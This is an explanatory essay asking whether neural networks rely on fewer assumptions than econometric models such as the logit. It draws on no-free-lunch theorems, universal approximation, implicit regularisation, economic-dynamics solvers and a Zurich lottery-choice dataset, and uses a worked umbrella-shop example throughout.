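# Do neural networks need fewer assumptions than econometric models?

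## What counts as an assumption in each kind of model

Econometrics uses statistics to measure economic relationships, such as the effect of a price on sales or of schooling on wages. The researcher usually starts with an equation from economic theory or convention, then uses data to estimate a handful of unknown numbers in it. A neural network is also an equation, but a far more flexible one. It chains together many simple units and can contain from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers. Economists now use both to forecast markets, price loans and options, and predict what people will choose.

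Whether econometric models rest on assumptions while networks learn from data, as people often say, depends a good deal on what counts as an assumption. If the word covers only what a researcher writes down before starting, networks have very few. A broader definition is more useful for comparing methods. It counts as an assumption anything other than the data at hand that makes a method favour some answers over others, stated or not. Machine-learning researchers use a closely related idea, inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases in Bayesian terms as "the a priori assumptions made about the desired function".

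### One purchase, two models

Suppose a shop sells umbrellas. It has charged various prices between 5 and 25 euros, and for each visitor it has recorded the day's price and whether the visitor bought. The owner wants to know the chance that a visitor buys at a given price. An econometrician would probably reach for the logit model, also known as logistic regression:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·price)))

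The inner part, a + b·price, is a straight line that can take any value, and the outer function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. The econometrician estimates a and b by choosing the values that make the recorded purchases most probable (maximum likelihood). Suppose the estimates are a = 3 and b = −0.2. Then 73% of visitors buy at 10 euros, 50% at 15 and 27% at 20. In this model, each extra euro cuts the odds of a purchase by 18% at every price, including prices the shop has never charged.

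The formula rests on assumptions about behaviour. Each visitor has an inclination to buy, which depends partly on the price and partly on a random term that the researcher cannot see, and buys if the total passes some threshold. A logistic distribution for the random term gives the logit, and a normal distribution gives the closely related probit. Charpentier, Flachaire and Ly (2018), in *Econometrics and Machine Learning*, point out that in such a model the straight line may be the wrong shape, or the distribution may be the wrong one.

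A feed-forward network, in which numbers flow one way from input to output, can do the same job. With one hidden layer of ten units it looks like this:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + w₁·tanh(c₁ + d₁·price) + … + w₁₀·tanh(c₁₀ + d₁₀·price))))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Each unit's c and d set where its curve bends and how sharply, and its w sets how much the unit counts. That makes 31 numbers to estimate instead of two. Training usually starts from small random values and repeatedly adjusts all 31 to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The owner can interpret the logit's b, but the network gives her only a predicted curve. Its individual weights have no usable meaning, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the curve.

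Without the hidden layer, and with the price connected directly to the output, the network is a logit, which is why Charpentier and colleagues say that one can view a logistic regression as a single neuron. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes both models the same way. The analyst picks a function class, which is the set of input-output rules the model can produce with different parameter values, and then searches it for the rule with the lowest average loss on the data. Economists tend to pick a small class whose members they can interpret, while machine-learning researchers pick a large one that a computer can search efficiently.

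### Five places where assumptions enter

With both kinds of model, researchers make assumptions when they choose the inputs and outcome, the functional form (the type of equation that links them), and the error distribution or loss function. They also make assumptions about how the data arose, whether that process stays stable, and identification, meaning the conditions under which unlimited data would reveal a quantity such as a causal effect.

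| Where it enters | Logit | Network | Does the network relax it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outcome | Price is the only input; a purchase on the day is the outcome | The same, though adding many more inputs is easier | Slightly |
| Functional form | The log of the odds is a straight line in price | A sum of ten S-curves, which can approximate most smooth shapes | Yes |
| Error distribution or loss | Logistic errors; independent visitors, for the margin of error | The same loss, with no named distribution and usually no margin of error | Partly |
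| Sampling and stability | Future visitors behave like past ones | The same | No |
| Identification | Nothing unrecorded moves both price and demand | The same, if the owner uses the curve to set prices | No |

The network does drop the logit's assumption about functional form. The logit rules out a group of customers who buy at any price, a sudden fall in sales at 10 euros, and a range of prices where a higher price attracts buyers because it suggests quality. The network can come close to all of these, and with enough hidden units it can approximate any continuous curve over a bounded range of prices.

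The benefit of that freedom varies by dataset. Charpentier and colleagues compared simple econometric models with flexible ones on several standard datasets, scoring predictions on observations not used to fit the models. Their flexible models were mostly ensembles of decision trees rather than networks, but the trade-off is the same. For Boston-area house prices, a linear regression had a mean squared error of 24.1 and a random forest 9.4. For American wages, the textbook equation in schooling, experience and sex did as well as anything else they tried, and better than all the tree methods. On sales of child car seats, a logit scored 0.954 and the best flexible model 0.931, on a scale where 1 means perfect ranking of the cases and 0.5 means guessing. That last dataset is simulated, so it may simply have a logit-like rule built in. More importantly, the linearity in the Boston regression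 was an assumption that an econometrician could revise, and its error fell to 11.8 once the researchers added interactions between variables and a kink in the effect of distance, both of which the flexible models had suggested.

Networks and logits differ less in their assumptions about the error distribution than they seem to. Charpentier and colleagues write that a network, unlike a logit, needs "no distribution hypothesis" about the outcome. But the usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome is the logit's negative log-likelihood, so both models are fitted by the same criterion. In the online complement to their article, they also say of this family of regressions that the outcome's distribution "is only an interpretation". The network does have the advantage that the choice between logistic and normal errors hardly matters, because its hidden layer can bend the line into any shape.

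The probability model lets the econometrician calculate a margin of error for b, but to do so she must assume something about how visitors' decisions relate to one another. Members of a family sheltering from the same shower, for example, will not decide independently. A network trained in the ordinary way gives no margin of error, so its user doesn't need this assumption. When the outcome is not simply yes or no, the choice of loss function also matters in its own right. If the outcome is income, squared error moves a model's predictions towards a group's average and absolute error moves them towards the median, which is quite different because income is skewed.

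Both models treat a shop's past visitors as a guide to future ones. Liang notes that error on held-out data, the standard evidence in defence of a flexible model, estimates performance on new data from the same distribution. If a rival shop opens next door in March, error on last year's held-out visitors is a poor guide to how well the model will predict in April.

Identification is the assumption people most easily overlook in a network. Suppose the shop charges 10 euros on dry days, when 20% of visitors buy, and 15 euros on rainy days, when 60% do, and nobody recorded the weather. The logit and the network will both predict these two rates, so both will show sales rising with price. That correctly forecasts sales on a 15-euro day as long as the owner keeps the same pricing habit. But it would be a very bad reason to raise the price on a dry day, and data on a million more visitors would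 not fix this. Econometricians have a formula for the error. In a linear regression that leaves out a relevant variable, the estimated effect equals the true effect plus the omitted variable's own effect multiplied by how strongly that variable moves with the included one. The network has the same problem, but no equivalent formula that a reader could apply by eye. Someone who only wants forecasts under the shop's existing pricing habits needs no identification assumption with either model, but a lender or a shop that wants to choose new prices does.

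### The case for "fewer assumptions"

The best-known case that algorithmic models need fewer assumptions is Breiman (2001), *Statistical Modeling*, which divides statisticians into two cultures. The first, in which he put 98% of statisticians, assumes that a particular random process generated the data, such as a linear regression with normal errors, and then estimates its parameters. The second treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well, such as a decision tree or a neural network. Breiman called the first approach "an a priori straight jacket". He objected that its assumptions were wrong and that the errors would go undetected. When he simulated seven-dimensional data with a known amount of curvature, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He wrote that the theory behind the algorithmic culture makes one assumption,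 that the observations are independent draws from a single unknown distribution.

*Quantitative methods in finance*, a lecture text by Vansteenberghe (2026), makes a stronger claim, telling students that machine learning "does not make any assumption on the data generating process". It presents this as following Charpentier and colleagues, but their claim concerned only the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. The naive Bayes classifier, a machine-learning method taught in the same chapter, is a counterexample to the broader claim. It predicts a worker's sex from wage, age and education by assuming that all three are normally distributed and unrelated to one another within each sex. In the sample, wage and education are correlated, at 0.47 among women and 0.34 among men. When an exercise in the chapter allows the three variables to be correlated, the number of men whom the classifier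 mistakes for women falls from 94 to 64. A neural network makes neither assumption, so this example counts only against the general claim about machine learning.

Still, the claim draws on a legitimate complaint about econometrics. In *The main reason why almost all econometric models are wrong*, the economist Lars Syll argues that econometrics needs "loads of assumptions", above all linearity and additivity. Linearity means that a change in an input has a proportional effect, so the tenth extra euro matters as much as the first. Additivity means that the effects of different inputs add up, so a price rise puts off rich and poor visitors equally. In a logit, both assumptions apply to the log of the odds rather than to the probability. Syll quotes Keynes, who reviewed an early econometric study of business cycles in 1939 and called it "ridiculous" to suppose that all economic forces behave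 like this.

This part of the complaint applies much less to a network, because its hidden units can make the effect of one input nonlinear and dependent on another input. But Syll's list, which is largely Keynes's, also includes the assumptions that the researcher has recorded every relevant factor, that the relationships stay stable over time, and that samples from different periods are comparable. These are in the rows of the table where using a network changes little or nothing. Anyone who accepts the whole critique therefore has as much reason to distrust a network trained on economic data as to distrust a regression.

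### What "fewer" could mean

The claim that neural networks need fewer assumptions might mean that their users state fewer, that the networks rely on fewer, or that the assumptions they rely on are weaker. The evidence differs for each meaning.

Papers on neural networks plainly state fewer assumptions than papers on econometric models. Breiman recalled that every article he opened in the leading journal of statistical theory began by assuming a model for the data, and papers on networks seldom do. But unstated assumptions can still have a large influence, as one of Breiman's experiments shows. He trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions. Each gave a different picture of the data, but all had about the same error on the test set. The starting weights therefore determined which solution the network reached,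 which makes them an assumption under the broad definition, though no one would think of listing them as one. Breiman describes the experiment in only two sentences, and one small network on one dataset can't show how common the effect is.

Counting assumptions doesn't show which model assumes less, because the count depends on how the assumptions are stated. The logit's assumption that the log-odds of purchase are linear in price can be counted as one assumption or as an unlimited number of restrictions, since two points on the curve determine the chance of purchase at every price. Any two assumptions can also be joined with "and" and counted as one. If the network's assumptions were listed as the number of layers and units, the choice of tanh, the loss, the starting weights, the size of each training step and when to stop, it would have more assumptions than the logit. Counting parameters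 is no better, because the logit has only two parameters but makes a stronger claim about the shape of the curve than the network, which has 31.

Strength is a better basis for comparison. One assumption is weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and more. The umbrella network nearly meets this test against the logit, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a hidden unit with a very small d lets the network approximate the logit as closely as one likes. Adding a direct link from price to output lets the network reproduce the logit exactly, which makes its assumption about functional form weaker by this definition. Economists have also begun to measure how much a given model rules out. But the test often can't rank two models. For example, a network that uses only price and a logit that uses price and weather each permit rules that the other excludes. The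 test also compares only the rules the models permit, not which of those rules the fitting procedure will choose.

### Hard and soft assumptions

It helps to separate hard assumptions from soft ones. A hard assumption excludes some rules altogether, while a soft one disfavours them but lets the data override that preference. The distinction comes from machine learning, where *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) contrasts "restriction biases", which limit the set of possible solutions, with soft biases, which keep the set large but favour some solutions in it.

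The umbrella example shows how the two connect. Give the network a direct link from the price, so that its inner part is a + b·price plus the ten hidden units, and train it to minimise

total loss + λ·(w₁² + … + w₁₀²)

The added term penalizes the weights of the hidden units by an amount that depends on λ, a number the owner sets. With λ at zero, this is an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, those weights shrink to zero and leave only the logit, which makes the straight line a hard assumption. For values in between, the straight line is a soft assumption, because the curve stays close to it unless bending reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. The total loss grows with the number of visitors and the penalty does not, so the fitted curve may be nearly a logit with fifty visitors, but with fifty thousand it will bend wherever their behaviour supports it.

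Such penalties are one form of regularisation, which is anything that pulls a fitted model towards simpler or smaller solutions. Some forms are explicit, such as weight decay (the penalty above, usually applied to all the weights) and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Others are by-products of training. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that deep networks tend towards simple fits even without an explicit penalty, and that this tendency strengthens as models grow. If so, anyone who uses a large network relies on a soft assumption of simplicity that they never chose and may not be able to describe.

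*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models, reports an objection to the distinction between hard and soft assumptions. The linguists Rawski and Heinz argue that any learner can compute only a fixed set of rules, and is to that extent under a hard constraint. This is correct, and it applies to the umbrella network, which cannot react to weather that nobody recorded and can only approximate a sudden drop at 10 euros with a steep slope. The paper replies that in large networks these limits matter less for what the model learns than its preferences among the rules it can compute. That seems the right emphasis for comparing networks with econometric models, though it makes the comparison harder, since a reader can see a hard assumption in the equation but has to infer most soft ones from how the fitted model behaves.

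Linear models can also use soft assumptions. Ridge regression, which puts the same squared penalty on a linear model's coefficients, dates from the 1960s. The difference, according to Charpentier and colleagues, is that econometricians have traditionally penalised complexity after fitting, when they choose between candidate models, whereas machine-learning methods include the penalty in the fitting itself.

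Liang discusses hybrid models, in which a network learns some parts and economic or statistical theory fixes or guides the rest. A hybrid for the umbrella shop could keep the logit's straight line in price but let a network estimate a and b for each visitor from other data the shop has, such as the time of day or past purchases. The owner could then read off b for any visitor and easily see if the model implied that some group buys more as the price goes up. But she could not discover from this model that the line should be curved.

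## What theorems say about learning without assumptions

A learning method with no assumptions, hard or soft, would have no basis for choosing between rules that fit the data equally well, and a finite set of observations always leaves many such rules. In the 1990s, Wolpert and Schaffer formalized this old worry about induction in results known as no-free-lunch theorems. A better-known theorem, that a network can approximate almost any rule, seems at first to suggest that networks can learn without assumptions.

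### Six kinds of day seen, two left to guess

To illustrate the basic result, suppose the owner of the umbrella shop now records three yes-or-no facts about each day: whether it rained, whether it was a weekend, and whether she charged the low price. She wants to predict whether she will sell out, and for simplicity we assume that these three facts fully determine the outcome. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of day, and a rule answers yes or no for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

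So far she has seen every kind of day except rainy weekends. She sold out on rainy weekdays at either price, and never on a dry day. The results for those six kinds of day rule out 252 of the 256 rules. The other four all match what she has seen and differ only in their predictions for rainy weekends.

| What happens on rainy weekends | Score if she predicts selling out at both prices | Score if she predicts selling out at neither |
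|---|---|---|
| Sells out at both prices | 100% | 0% |
| Sells out at the low price only | 50% | 50% |
| Sells out at the high price only | 50% | 50% |
| Sells out at neither price | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The first prediction extends the pattern in the data, as a logit or a network probably would, while the second goes against it and would strike most people as unreasonable. Yet if the four rules are equally likely, both predictions average 50% accuracy, as does any other way of guessing, because on each kind of unseen day she sells out under exactly two of the four rules. A larger network would not help, and neither would ten more years of records unless they included a rainy weekend.

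Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through the same case with bowls of oatmeal. They also present the general version, in which chance plays a part in the outcomes and every method still has an average error of one half on unseen yes-or-no cases. Wolpert concluded that all learning methods are equivalent on average. On this view, even cross-validation, which means choosing the method that predicts best on held-out data, is no more justified than choosing the one that predicts worst.

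### What the average assumes

The calculation gives all 256 rules the same probability, which is a very strong assumption even though it looks neutral. It is the same as supposing that someone tossed a separate coin for each of the eight kinds of day. Six of the results then reveal nothing about the other two, so all methods do equally badly. Rao and colleagues, early critics whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

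Wolpert answered that anyone who stops weighting all learning problems equally must choose other weights, which could favour one method as easily as another. He therefore thought the burden was on the person using a method to show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is Wolpert's, because he needs equal weights to reach his conclusion. They also doubt that it is meaningful to say the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems.

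They still accept a weaker claim that needs no averaging. For any method that goes mechanically from data to a conclusion, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. If the owner's customers all leave town on rainy weekends, the pattern-following method gets both unseen cases wrong and the perverse one gets both right. Every purely data-driven method therefore has an inductive bias, including every neural network once its architecture and training procedure are fixed. This refutes the literal claim that networks learn from data alone.

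We can still say that some methods are better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most standard methods take both the data and a model or class of rules that the user supplies. A guarantee can then be relative to that class. The simplest such method picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. With N rules in the class and n independent observations, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln N / (2n)). With 1,000 recorded days, this bound is 5.3 percentage points for all 256 umbrella rules and 8.3 for a class of a million rules. Picking the rule with the most errors is similarly guaranteed to give an expected error rate close to that of the worst rule in the class, so the two methods are not equally good.

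This does not contradict the table above, which scores only the kinds of day that the owner has never met. The guarantee covers all future days in their usual proportions, and after 1,000 independent days, any kind she still hasn't met must be rare. But the guarantee depends on the days being independent draws from an unchanging source. It also doesn't ensure that the best rule in the class is any good. Econometricians have always had the same problem, because maximum likelihood finds a good logit but doesn't show whether a logit suits the customers.

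This account fits neural networks less well. The class of rules for a very large network is so big that a bound of this kind guarantees nothing, yet such networks often predict well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that separating the method from the model is "much more contentious" in deep learning. With a logit, a critic can at least ask the researcher to defend a particular equation.

### Can one preference serve for most problems?

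Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, accept the mathematics but argue that it matters little in practice. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A million zeros need only a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about as long as the list itself. Nearly all possible datasets are like the coin tosses, so an average over all of them gives almost no weight to data with patterns. Real datasets do have patterns, and the researchers showed that a trained network plus a list of corrections can store the labels of many of them in far less space than the labels take up alone.

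They then tested whether networks have a matching preference for simplicity. In one experiment, they converted tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with each column as a pixel, and trained a small image-recognition network on them. Such networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is meaningless for columns in a table. The networks still predicted well, and a theoretical bound based on how far the fitted networks could be compressed came close to explaining their test errors. In another experiment, the probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to number sequences fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce them. Even GPT-2 models with random weights, which had seen no data, produced simple repetitive sequences much more often than chance would. At least part of the preference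 for simplicity is therefore present before training.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude from this that one flexible learner with a soft preference for simple rules can handle a wide range of problems. They demonstrated this by blending a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on big datasets, and penalising the large network's share of the blend. The combination did well on both. They also argue that choosing between models takes little data. Someone who picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples can be more than 99% sure that its validation error is within 3.4 percentage points of its error on new data.

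Economists seldom have 20,000 independent examples. A century of monthly data has 1,200 observations, and because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the margin would be about 14 points even if the months were independent. That is larger than any advantage a forecaster is likely to have in guessing whether the stock market will rise. The evidence for shared structure also comes mostly from images, text and ordinary tables. It is less clear that it extends to asset returns, where most of the variation looks much like coin tosses.

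Both papers reject weighting all rules equally, and both accept that a learner needs some bias. They differ over whether the user has to supply a suitable bias for each problem. If Goldblum and colleagues are right, a network user can often get by without an assumption tailored to the problem, but still relies on the general assumption that the truth is simple, by a standard that happens to suit the network. The no-free-lunch results show that this is an assumption, but give no reason to think it false.

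### Universal approximation

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proves the theorem that people most often cite for the flexibility of neural networks. It shows that a network with a single hidden layer of S-shaped units can approximate any Borel measurable function as closely as one likes, given enough units. Practically any rule an economist could write down is Borel measurable, including rules with sudden jumps.

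The case of one input shows why this works. A steep S-curve is nearly a step, and subtracting a second step that starts slightly further along leaves a narrow block. A row of blocks of different heights can trace any reasonable curve, much as a bar chart does, and more blocks give a closer fit.

Neural networks share this property with polynomials, which can also approximate any continuous curve over a bounded range. Weierstrass showed this in the nineteenth century, and the 1989 proof uses a generalisation of his theorem. An econometrician who keeps adding powers of price to a regression is therefore also using a universal approximator, but the regression still requires assumptions.

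The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not how many observations are needed to find them or whether training would reach them. Breiman's repeated training runs showed that the starting point can determine where training stops.

The theorem also doesn't help outside the range of the data. In the umbrella network, every tanh unit levels off at −1 or 1 when the price is high enough, so the predicted chance of a purchase eventually becomes constant. The prediction of the logit from the previous section keeps falling, to 0.7% at 40 euros. The shop has never charged more than 25 euros, so its sales records can't show which prediction is right. A network with rectified linear units, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, would make a third prediction, because its inner part eventually becomes a straight line. Here the choice of unit shapes the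 predictions just as the choice of a functional form would, though users tend to regard it as a technical detail.

### How much data flexibility costs

Statisticians have a standard benchmark for the price of not knowing the functional form. Let d be the number of inputs and s the smoothness of the true rule, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it before it becomes erratic. If that is all the researcher knows, then the best possible method has a squared error that shrinks, in the worst case, in proportion to

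n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where n is the number of observations. For a correct parametric model, such as a logit when the truth really is a logit, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The table compares the two for s = 2, which means a curve with a well-behaved second derivative.

| Method and number of inputs | Data needed to halve the squared error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
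| Correct parametric model | 2 times as much | 10 times |
| Flexible method, 1 input | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| Flexible method, 5 inputs | 4.8 times | 178 times |
| Flexible method, 10 inputs | 11 times | about 3,200 times |
| Flexible method, 20 inputs | 64 times | 1 million times |

Flexibility has very little downside with one input, but using a flexible method with twenty is close to hopeless. Statisticians call this problem the curse of dimensionality. It arises because a flexible method predicts a case from similar cases, and with twenty inputs hardly any two cases are similar in every respect.

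Stronger assumptions reduce the amount of data needed. If the true rule has ten well-behaved derivatives instead of two, halving the error with twenty inputs takes 4 times the data instead of 64. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, a method that uses this fact can learn as fast as if there were only one input, and the figure falls to 2.4. Additivity is one of the assumptions that Syll and Keynes objected to, and econometricians gain this smaller data requirement by making it. The parametric figures hold only if the model is correct. If it isn't, the error eventually stops falling even with more data, and a flexible method will eventually do better.

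The benchmark describes the hardest rule of a given smoothness, and a network may do much better on an easier one. If real rules tend to be simple, as Goldblum and colleagues believe, that would help explain why networks with thousands of inputs work at all.

In *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018) worked out conditions under which economists can rely on a deep network as one step in a larger calculation. Suppose a retailer wants to know the average effect of mailing a catalogue on purchases. One network predicts what each customer would spend, another predicts who receives a catalogue, and a formula combines their predictions into a single estimate with a margin of error. For that margin to be valid, the networks' typical error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of customers, so sixteen times the data must more than halve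 the error.

At the benchmark rate, this requires s to be greater than d/2, so a rule with twenty continuous inputs must have more than ten derivatives. Farrell and colleagues could prove only a slower rate for the standard fully connected network, so their guarantee requires even more smoothness. The proof gives an upper bound on the error, so networks may do better. Farrell and colleagues' application used data on about 300,000 customers with 150 recorded characteristics. Nobody could check from such data whether the true rule has the necessary derivatives.

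Their other conditions are milder. The loss must not change too sharply when a prediction changes slightly, and it must rise in a regular way as predictions move away from the truth. Squared error and the logit's loss both qualify. The causal step also assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both who receives a catalogue and what they buy. This identification assumption failed in the umbrella shop when nobody wrote down the weather. So networks can have a valid margin of error, but their users then need some of the assumptions that ordinary prediction doesn't require.

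Econometricians in the 1990s would have found these ideas familiar. Halbert White, who proved the 1989 theorem with two coauthors, was an econometrician, and he and Kuan wrote a survey of neural networks for the profession in 1994. Chen and White showed in 1999 that networks with one hidden layer could learn quickly enough for this kind of two-step estimate, and Farrell and colleagues build on that work. Econometricians call such methods sieve estimators. The researcher starts with a small family of curves and enlarges it as the data grow, for example by adding powers of price. Unlike that example, a network also learns the building blocks of the curves.

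### How training chooses among rules that fit

Large networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training observations. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and something other than the data has to determine which one training finds. This is clearest in linear models, and a small example can show it.

Suppose there is one observation, with inputs 1 and 2 and outcome 5, and the model is w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit perfectly, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights at each step in proportion to the inputs. If it starts from zero, it can therefore move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and it stops at (1, 2), where the fit is perfect. The squares of those weights add up to 5, the smallest total of any perfect fit, compared with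 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Mathematicians call this the minimum-norm solution, a norm being a measure of size. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty shrinks towards zero, but gradient descent reaches it without a penalty.

The choice of weights affects predictions for new cases, even when the training data are the same. Given inputs 1 and 0, the minimum-norm solution predicts 1, while the weights (5, 0) predict 5. Training that started from (4, 0) instead of zero would end at (4.2, 0.4) and predict 4.2.

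For networks, the relevant size is usually that of the whole input-output curve, and a "small" curve tends to be flat or gently sloping. In *Spooky Boundaries at a Distance*, Kahou, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2024) note that proofs exist for overparameterised linear regression and some related methods, but for networks only in limiting cases. They treat the preference for flat curves as an observed regularity and use it to explain something that had puzzled macroeconomists who use networks.

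### Long-run conditions that nobody imposed

Many economic models describe people who look ahead, which makes today's outcome depend on the distant future. In a simple model of asset prices, today's price equals today's dividend plus the discounted price tomorrow:

p(t) = y(t) + β·p(t+1)

One solution is the fundamental price, the discounted sum of all future dividends. But the equation also holds exactly if one adds a bubble that grows by a factor of 1/β every period. With β = 0.9, a bubble of 0.1 grows to about 2.1 after 29 periods. Economists exclude bubbles by separately requiring the discounted price to approach zero in the very long run. This is a hard assumption about the infinitely distant future and is awkward to impose on a computer. Researchers who solved such models with neural networks had mostly left it out and still got sensible answers.

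To test why, Kahou and colleagues trained a network with about 50,000 parameters to satisfy the pricing equation at 30 dates, from 0 to 29, without the no-bubble condition. They repeated this from 100 random starting points. When dividends settled to a steady level, the network found the fundamental price. Its errors up to date 10 were negligible on average and well within 0.1% at the 90th percentile of the runs. When dividends kept growing, the 90th percentile error was around 0.5% up to date 10 and nearly 2% at date 30. In that version, the researchers gave the network a factor that could grow exponentially, but not the growth rate, so the design did include some economic knowledge.

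They did the same with the neoclassical growth model, in which a planner divides each period's output between consumption and new capital. Without a long-run condition called a transversality condition, the equations also allow a path on which the planner saves more and more, capital builds up, and consumption falls toward zero. The networks avoided this path in all the reported runs. Their median error for capital stayed below 0.1% even at dates beyond the training grid, and training on nine grid points gave nearly the same short-run accuracy. In a version with two possible long-run levels of capital, the networks' solutions usually converged to the correct one, with mistakes only when the starting point was close to the boundary between the two.

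Ebrahimi Kahou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Inductive Bias in Machine Learning Aligns with Optimality in Economic Dynamics*, repeated both exercises in continuous time. Besides networks, they used a kernel method, a flexible form of regression whose bias toward small solutions can be described exactly in mathematical terms. They trained both methods on dates 0 to 30 and tested them up to date 40, and both recovered the right paths almost perfectly. They also proved that the kernel method's result converges to the smallest solution of the equations as the number of dates grows.

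The explanation is that networks tend to avoid steep paths, and the paths economists reject happen to be steep. Economists reject paths with bubbles or runaway saving because they conflict with rational planning. In the growth model, the wrong path leads to roughly 10 to 20 times as much capital as the right one, so capital has to grow much faster from the same starting point.

Both papers also argue that the bubble-free price is always the smallest solution. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because it uses the triangle inequality, which only puts an upper limit on the size of a path with a bubble. If the fundamental price is falling, a small bubble can flatten the path for a while. In the example that Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues use, the price falls from 4 towards 1, and over the first 30 periods a starting bubble of about 0.03 gives a lower total of squared slopes than no bubble.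 Over an infinite horizon, any bubble gives a higher total, because its slope grows without limit. The methods still found the right price in this example, so the weakness is more in the explanation than in the results.

In an appendix, Kahou and colleagues solved the growth model again with a network that gives the planner's decision for each level of capital. The network found the right solution in every case when it represented next period's capital, but the wrong one in every case when it represented consumption, even though the economic equations and parameters were the same. The errors in the equations were tiny both times and, if anything, smaller for the wrong solution. On the wrong path consumption falls towards zero, so a preference for small, flat curves no longer steers the network away from it.

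The user's choice between two equivalent ways of writing the model therefore decided whether the planner behaved sensibly, and the usual measure of fit did not show when it failed to. Kahou and colleagues advise representing whichever quantity would explode if the long-run condition failed. This is good advice, but only someone who already knows the condition can follow it. The networks replaced a hard assumption in the program with a soft one, and the researchers could tell that the soft one was working only because they had the textbook solution for comparison.

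These networks were also solving equations economists had written down, without any observations of real prices or capital. The studies are good evidence about which solution training selects when several fit, but they can't show how often that tendency suits real economic data.

### Deciding what the variables are

All the theorems above take the inputs and the outcome as given. Choosing them involves a different kind of assumption, which philosophers call ontological, about what exists in society and how its parts depend on one another. For example, a regression that estimates how family structure affects a child's results at school needs a variable for family structure, and whoever codes it has to decide whether to count a grandparent in the home or a parent's new partner.

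Networks have an advantage here because they can construct their own internal representation of the data. A researcher could train one on text messages between the people around a child without defining what a family is. Polhill and Salt, who build computer models of social systems, even suggest that networks have hardly any ontology beyond the labels on their inputs and outputs.

That goes too far, because someone still has to collect the messages. If a research assistant gathers messages from parents and grandparents but not from family friends, the network cannot learn about the friends, and the researcher will answer a narrower question than intended. With survey data, the designers have already chosen the categories. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict outcomes such as children's school grades, entrants who used networks worked with interviews of the mother, father,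 child and "primary caregiver".

The architecture can also impose assumptions of this kind. Some networks process their inputs in one direction, so their representation of each item can depend on earlier items but not later ones. Suppose a researcher uses one to model how a company reaches a decision, and enters the chief executive first, then the managers, then the marketing department. The network can represent the department as depending on the chief executive, but not the reverse. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can relax this restriction by learning from the data which items depend on which.

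A network trained on raw text or images can therefore do without some of the categories that a regression needs, but most economic data do not come in that form. An official unemployment rate, for example, normally leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking for one, and a network that uses the rate as an input depends on that definition.

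## Laboratory choices: measuring what a model rules out

Experiments on lotteries mostly avoid this problem, because the experimenter sets the prizes and probabilities and everyone agrees on what they are. Many people answer the same question, so researchers can also estimate how accurately anyone could predict the answers from the prizes and probabilities alone, which other economic data rarely allow. They can then check how close a particular model comes to that accuracy.

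Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper collected a widely used set of such answers from 179 people in Zurich in 2003. One question offered a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs and a 5% chance of nothing. Each participant gave a certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would accept instead of the lottery. The lottery pays 19 francs on average, but *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) reports a mean answer of 15.16 francs, with individual answers from 1 to 20.

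### Two theories of the 20-franc lottery

In expected utility theory, people weight the utility of each prize by its probability. A common version gives a prize of z francs the utility z^α, where an α below 1 means that each extra franc matters less than the one before. The lottery is then worth

20 × 0.95^(1/α)

francs, which matches the mean answer if α is about 0.19. But with that α, a 50% chance of 20 francs would be worth less than 50 centimes, which is clearly far too low. One curve for the utility of money can't easily explain both caution about a near-certain win and ordinary behaviour at even odds.

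Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed, also lets people distort probabilities. (It treats losses differently from gains too, but that doesn't matter here.) A popular version replaces the probability p of the larger prize with the weight

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

When γ is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, while δ shifts all the weights up or down. For the larger of two groups in a later Zurich experiment, the published estimates are α = 0.90, γ = 0.43 and δ = 0.86. With these values, a 95% chance of 20 francs gets a weight of 0.75 and is worth 14.60 francs. A 50% chance is worth 8.49 francs, and a 5% chance is worth 3.25 francs, more than three times its average payoff.

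Prospect theory becomes expected utility when γ and δ equal 1, so its assumptions are weaker than expected utility's in the sense used earlier. But that doesn't show how much weaker they are, or how either theory's assumptions compare with a network's.

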